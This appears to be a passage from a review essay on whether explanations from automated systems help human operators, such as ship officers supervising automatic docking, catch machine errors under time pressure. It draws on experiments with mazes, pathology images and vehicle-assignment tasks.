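Much probably depends on whether the information replaces work that the operator would otherwise have to do:

change in effort = effort of reading the information − effort it saves

The heatmap can reduce a controller's effort even though it adds information to the screen. Without it, a controller who wonders whether an aircraft could turn left has to work out where it would go. Similarly, a nuclear operator who can see what the automation is doing to a pump doesn't have to infer it from other readings.

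By this reasoning, the docking bars are less likely to reduce workload than a line that shows the vessel's stopping distance. The line replaces an estimate that the officer has to make anyway. Officers don't normally work out how much velocity or heading influenced a neural network, so reading the bars is mostly an extra task, though it might still be worthwhile if the bars reveal an error.

Experts may read a familiar display faster, but they may also need less help with the judgment it replaces. Results from the controllers in Toulouse give little support to a simple rule about expertise, since the heatmap lowered the workload index equally in both groups even though the experts liked it less. With only 21 people, Cartocci and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Their results do show that experts' display preferences are a poor substitute for measuring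 their workload.

The difficulty of the situation also matters. The controllers expected the system's support to be less useful with two aircraft than with several, and one of the four officers who tried the contrastive explanations made a similar point about ships. An explanation of a simple encounter may tell operators what they can already see. In a complex encounter it can save them work, but they also have less attention to spare for reading it.

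None of these studies tested trained operators who had only ten seconds to read a full explanation before they had to act. A useful trial of the docking display would have officers watch the approach on a simulator while monitoring other traffic, and decide before a fixed deadline whether to intervene. The researchers would need to compare the bars with the vessel picture alone, and count what the officers missed elsewhere as well as ask them how hard they had worked.

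## Whether explanations help people catch the machine's errors when time is short

An officer supervising an automatic docking makes it safer only by stopping the network when it is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. A display can be quick to read and leave workload unchanged without improving that judgement. The most important test of an explanation is whether it helps operators reject more of the machine's wrong actions without rejecting more of its right ones.

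How often people agree with the machine is a poor measure of whether they catch its errors. Suppose officers supervise 100 simulated dockings and the network makes a serious mistake in 10.

| | Network right (90 dockings) | Network wrong (10 dockings) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer lets it continue | 80 without the explanation, 88 with it | 3 without, 6 with |
| Officer takes over | 10 without, 2 with | 7 without, 4 with |

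With the explanation, the officers agree with the network in 94 dockings instead of 83 and make the right decision in 92 instead of 87. Both figures rise even though the officers catch only 4 of the 10 mistakes instead of 7. The explanation prevents eight needless takeovers but lets through three more mistakes, so it does more harm than good if a missed mistake is more than about 2.7 times (8 ÷ 3) as bad as a needless takeover. At a quay, a missed mistake may cause a collision, whereas a needless takeover usually means docking by hand.

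Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of the machine's wrong outputs that people accept, which in this example rises from 30% to 60%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used such measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, but only 13 reported over-reliance separately. In 20 of the 22, people answered before seeing the machine's answer, so researchers can tell whether the machine misled them or they would have made the same mistake alone.

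### The SHAP alert study

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), an early test of feature attributions, used a task much like an operator's. Across two experiments, 159 people judged whether a model's alerts were correct. Every alert came with the model's confidence and the feature values, and some also came with SHAP attributions.

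The 102 participants in the first experiment were undergraduates on a machine learning course. The model flagged people it expected to earn more than $50,000 a year, based on five features. Each student judged ten alerts without the attributions and then judged the same ten with them. Their accuracy was 59% without the attributions and 61% with them, and a statistical test showed that any real difference was probably smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, the students rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale, and the ratings of 4.74 without the attributions and 4.81 with them were not meaningfully different either.

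The second experiment had 57 participants, mostly graduate students, and used a model that predicted school grades from 13 features. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant difference in accuracy or effort. They couldn't draw a conclusion about speed because the response times did not suit their statistical method.

The attributions affected what people thought about. When a pupil's plans for higher education had a large attribution, 8 of 27 people mentioned those plans in their reasons, compared with 1 of 17 who saw no attributions. But drawing attention to a feature did not help people decide whether the alert was right. In the first experiment, the students relied mainly on the feature values and the model's confidence, which worried Weerts and colleagues because such scores are often inaccurate.

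The study is old, and its participants were students. Its accuracy figure also combines correct alerts with false ones, so a small gain on correct alerts could have hidden a small loss on false ones, as in the docking example.

### Reasons that make a wrong answer convincing

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) report that feature-based explanations increased over-reliance without improving decisions. Example-based explanations worked better in their study. Raees and Papangelis, however, list both kinds among the methods that had no effect on whether people relied on the machine appropriately.

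Written explanations can have the same problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict incomes or school results with help from a language model. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy did not change meaningfully.

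*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares raters who worked alone with raters who had various kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgement had less than half the odds of being right that unaided raters had (e^−0.768 = 0.46). If unaided raters were right 70% of the time, for example, raters who saw all three would be right about 52% of the time. Raters who saw only the model's judgement also did worse than unaided raters, but the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

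The contrastive explanations for avoidance manoeuvres and the nuclear map could also have this effect, because both leave out reasons against the machine's answer. An operator who sees only supporting reasons has little information to help them notice when the answer is wrong.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

None of those experiments put people under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did, and its participants were experts. In the study, 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked alone, then two weeks later estimated the same images with an AI's suggestion on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

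To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each person had moved towards the AI's figure:

reliance = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ (|final estimate − AI's estimate| + |final estimate − first estimate|)

If a pathologist first estimated 20%, the AI suggested 40% and the final estimate was 35%, reliance is 15 ÷ (5 + 15) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the pathologist kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's figure. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

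The measure counts every change as reliance on the AI, so a pathologist who moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, would still score 0.25. People may also change their minds over two weeks for reasons unrelated to the AI. But a second analysis, which estimated how much weight each figure had in the final answer, had a similar result. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, and the weight of the pathologist's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

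Relying on the AI was partly sensible, because the pathologists made smaller errors with it. Without the AI, their average error rose from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3 under the countdown. With the AI, it rose from 11.7 points to 12.2.

The AI reduced the average error, but it caused more wrong decisions than it prevented at the 25% mark, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for a common DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with the AI, a pathologist whose first estimate was on the other side of that mark switched to the AI's side. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38.

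These harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in each condition, or about 7% of assessments. Their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but that difference is uncertain because each group had only 19 cases.

The AI's suggestion always came with explanations (example images and markings on the cells it had detected). The experiment therefore shows how time pressure affected people who had both the suggestion and the explanations, but not whether they would have caught more errors with the suggestion alone.

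### When the pressure comes

The effect of time pressure can depend on whether people see the machine's answer before or after forming their own. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%, always with a short reason.

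In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online each worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each puzzle, but they could keep working after the timer ran out. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half a point for accuracy, and accepting one from the machine counted as over-reliance.

| Help | Timers | Accuracy score | Time per puzzle | Over-reliance |
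|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 s | Not applicable |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 s | Not applicable |
| AI's answer shown first | No | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
| AI's answer shown first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | No | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | Yes | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

When the AI's answer came first, the timers almost halved the time people took and increased over-reliance by 18 percentage points. The accuracy score fell by only 0.03, because the AI was mostly correct and copying it usually gave the right answer. A designer who looked only at speed and accuracy would have missed the increase in over-reliance, which matters most to an operator.

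An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues gave a weaker result. Each of 159 different people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and over-reliance showed no significant rise when the timers were on. People who had worked with a timer tended to keep their quick habits when it was removed. If operators do the same, those who practise only under time pressure may check less even when they have time.

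People who accepted many of the AI's wrong answers in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Under time pressure, this group scored no better than the AI alone, while people who accepted fewer wrong answers did better than both the AI alone and unaided people.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people spatial reasoning and quantity estimation tasks. They separately varied the time people had to give their own answer and the time they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the time before the first answer depended on the task. People who had less time to consider the suggestion were less likely to follow it.

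This seems to contradict the results from the alien puzzles, but both results fit the explanation that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have. If they saw the AI's answer first, they keep it, and if they had already given their own, they keep that.

The officer at the quay is more like someone who sees the AI's answer first, because the network is already steering and continues unless the officer acts. Asking for the officer's own judgement first would reduce over-reliance, but in the timed puzzles it added 14 seconds, which is more than the officer has for reading. The officer could instead make part of the judgement before the approach begins, for example by deciding what speed would be too high at 20 metres from the berth.

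### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice about effort rather than an unavoidable weakness of human judgement. People can do the task themselves, check the machine's answer, or accept it unchecked. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. If checking takes as much effort as the task itself, many people will accept the answer.

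They set this out in words, but a simple version fits in one line:

checking is worthwhile if: chance that it prevents a mistake × cost of that mistake > cost of checking

or, in symbols, p × V > C. People don't calculate this, and they may misjudge all three quantities, but the rule predicts when they will make the effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with 731 people recruited online, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about four times in five. In some versions, it also highlighted its route. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

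| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | Highlighting the route reduced it in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 |
| Form of the explanation | Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation |
| Visibility of the mistake | It fell to zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, though only 15 people saw this version |
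| Payment for a correct answer | It was lower at 50 cents than at 1 cent |

In the fifth study, people put a higher value on an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

These results are the best evidence that an explanation can help people catch errors, and they suggest using explanations that people can check against their surroundings. The highlighted route shows the AI's plan on the surroundings, so a person can compare it with the walls. Attributions would have shown that the AI had given 40% of the weight to the upper left corner, which would not help people check whether the exit is correct.

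Suppose, with invented times, that an officer needs 8 seconds to judge an approach to the quay by eye. Comparing a line that shows the vessel's stopping distance with the quay might take 2 seconds, a quarter as long. The four bars might take 4 seconds to read, but they don't show whether the vessel will stop, so the officer would still have to judge the approach by eye. That would take 12 seconds in total, half as long again as working without the bars.

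Operators also face a time limit, which the mazes did not have. An officer with 5 seconds left can't make a 12-second check, however much depends on it, so higher stakes can encourage checking only when there is enough time for it.

Checking was also unusually reliable in the maze studies, because a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong route. On a ship, a faulty sensor may distort both the plan and the chart, so comparing them may not reveal the error. In the alien puzzles, the AI's reason made it easy to confirm that a medicine was acceptable, but not that it was the best one. When an easy check covers only part of the question, people may not check the rest.

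### Accepting or rejecting advice about vehicles

Experiments in which people assign unmanned vehicles to missions are closer to an operator's work. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, a decision aid recommended a vehicle and was sometimes wrong. People could check its advice with a calculator, but lost money by doing so. When a decision put more money at risk, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, as the argument about costs predicts, but also reported a higher workload.

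A more transparent display made people check less without making their decisions more accurate. They seem to have used the extra information instead of the calculator, which saved them money. On a ship, though, operators could look at the explanation instead of out of the window.

Other results from this kind of task are more favourable. Tatasciore et al. (2024) found that showing people the reasoning behind the advice helped them use it more accurately and reach correct decisions faster.

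Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated system's advice. People with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from the shorter time. As a hypothetical example, if the shorter time reduced accuracy from 80% to 70% with a plain display, it might reduce accuracy from 86% to 76% with a transparent one.

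This is probably the most relevant result for the officer at the quay, since 12 seconds is close to the 10 available for reading. It supports showing information that helps a person judge a proposal. The study didn't test attributions, or whether operators notice a problem without a prompt.

### What laypeople and clinicians can't show

The maze, alien and narrative experiments all used members of the public recruited online, and the SHAP study used students. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments also relied on novices. These participants had no professional knowledge they could use to challenge the machine, and they had little to lose by making mistakes.

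Trained operators may do better. In the pathology study, reliance fell by about 0.06 with each level of experience on a four-level scale, so the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with laypeople on teaching decisions. When an incorrect AI gave only its answer, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the laypeople 76%. When it also gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Expertise reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it, and a fluent explanation may cancel some of the benefit.

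Findings from pathologists apply better to operators than findings from the public do, because the pathologists had professional knowledge and worked against a ten-second limit. But they judged still images one at a time, and nothing happened until they answered. A docking vessel keeps moving while the officer reads the explanation, and the system goes ahead unless the officer objects.

The machine's error rate may matter even more. The maze AI was wrong about one time in five, the alien AI failed to give the best answer two times in five, and the pathology AI made substantial errors on about half the images. An automatic docking system that failed nearly that often would not be put into service. An officer may supervise a system that fails once in 1,000 dockings for years without seeing a mistake, and any one check is very unlikely to prevent an accident. By the cost-of-checking rule, even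 a quick check may then not seem worthwhile.

Rare errors are also hard to study. If the machine fails once in 1,000 dockings, researchers would need to observe about 10,000 dockings to see ten failures. A simulator can produce failures more often, but officers who see one every hour will be more suspicious than they are at work. Researchers could reduce this problem by having officers supervise many uneventful dockings before the first failure, then comparing how many officers in each display group catch it.
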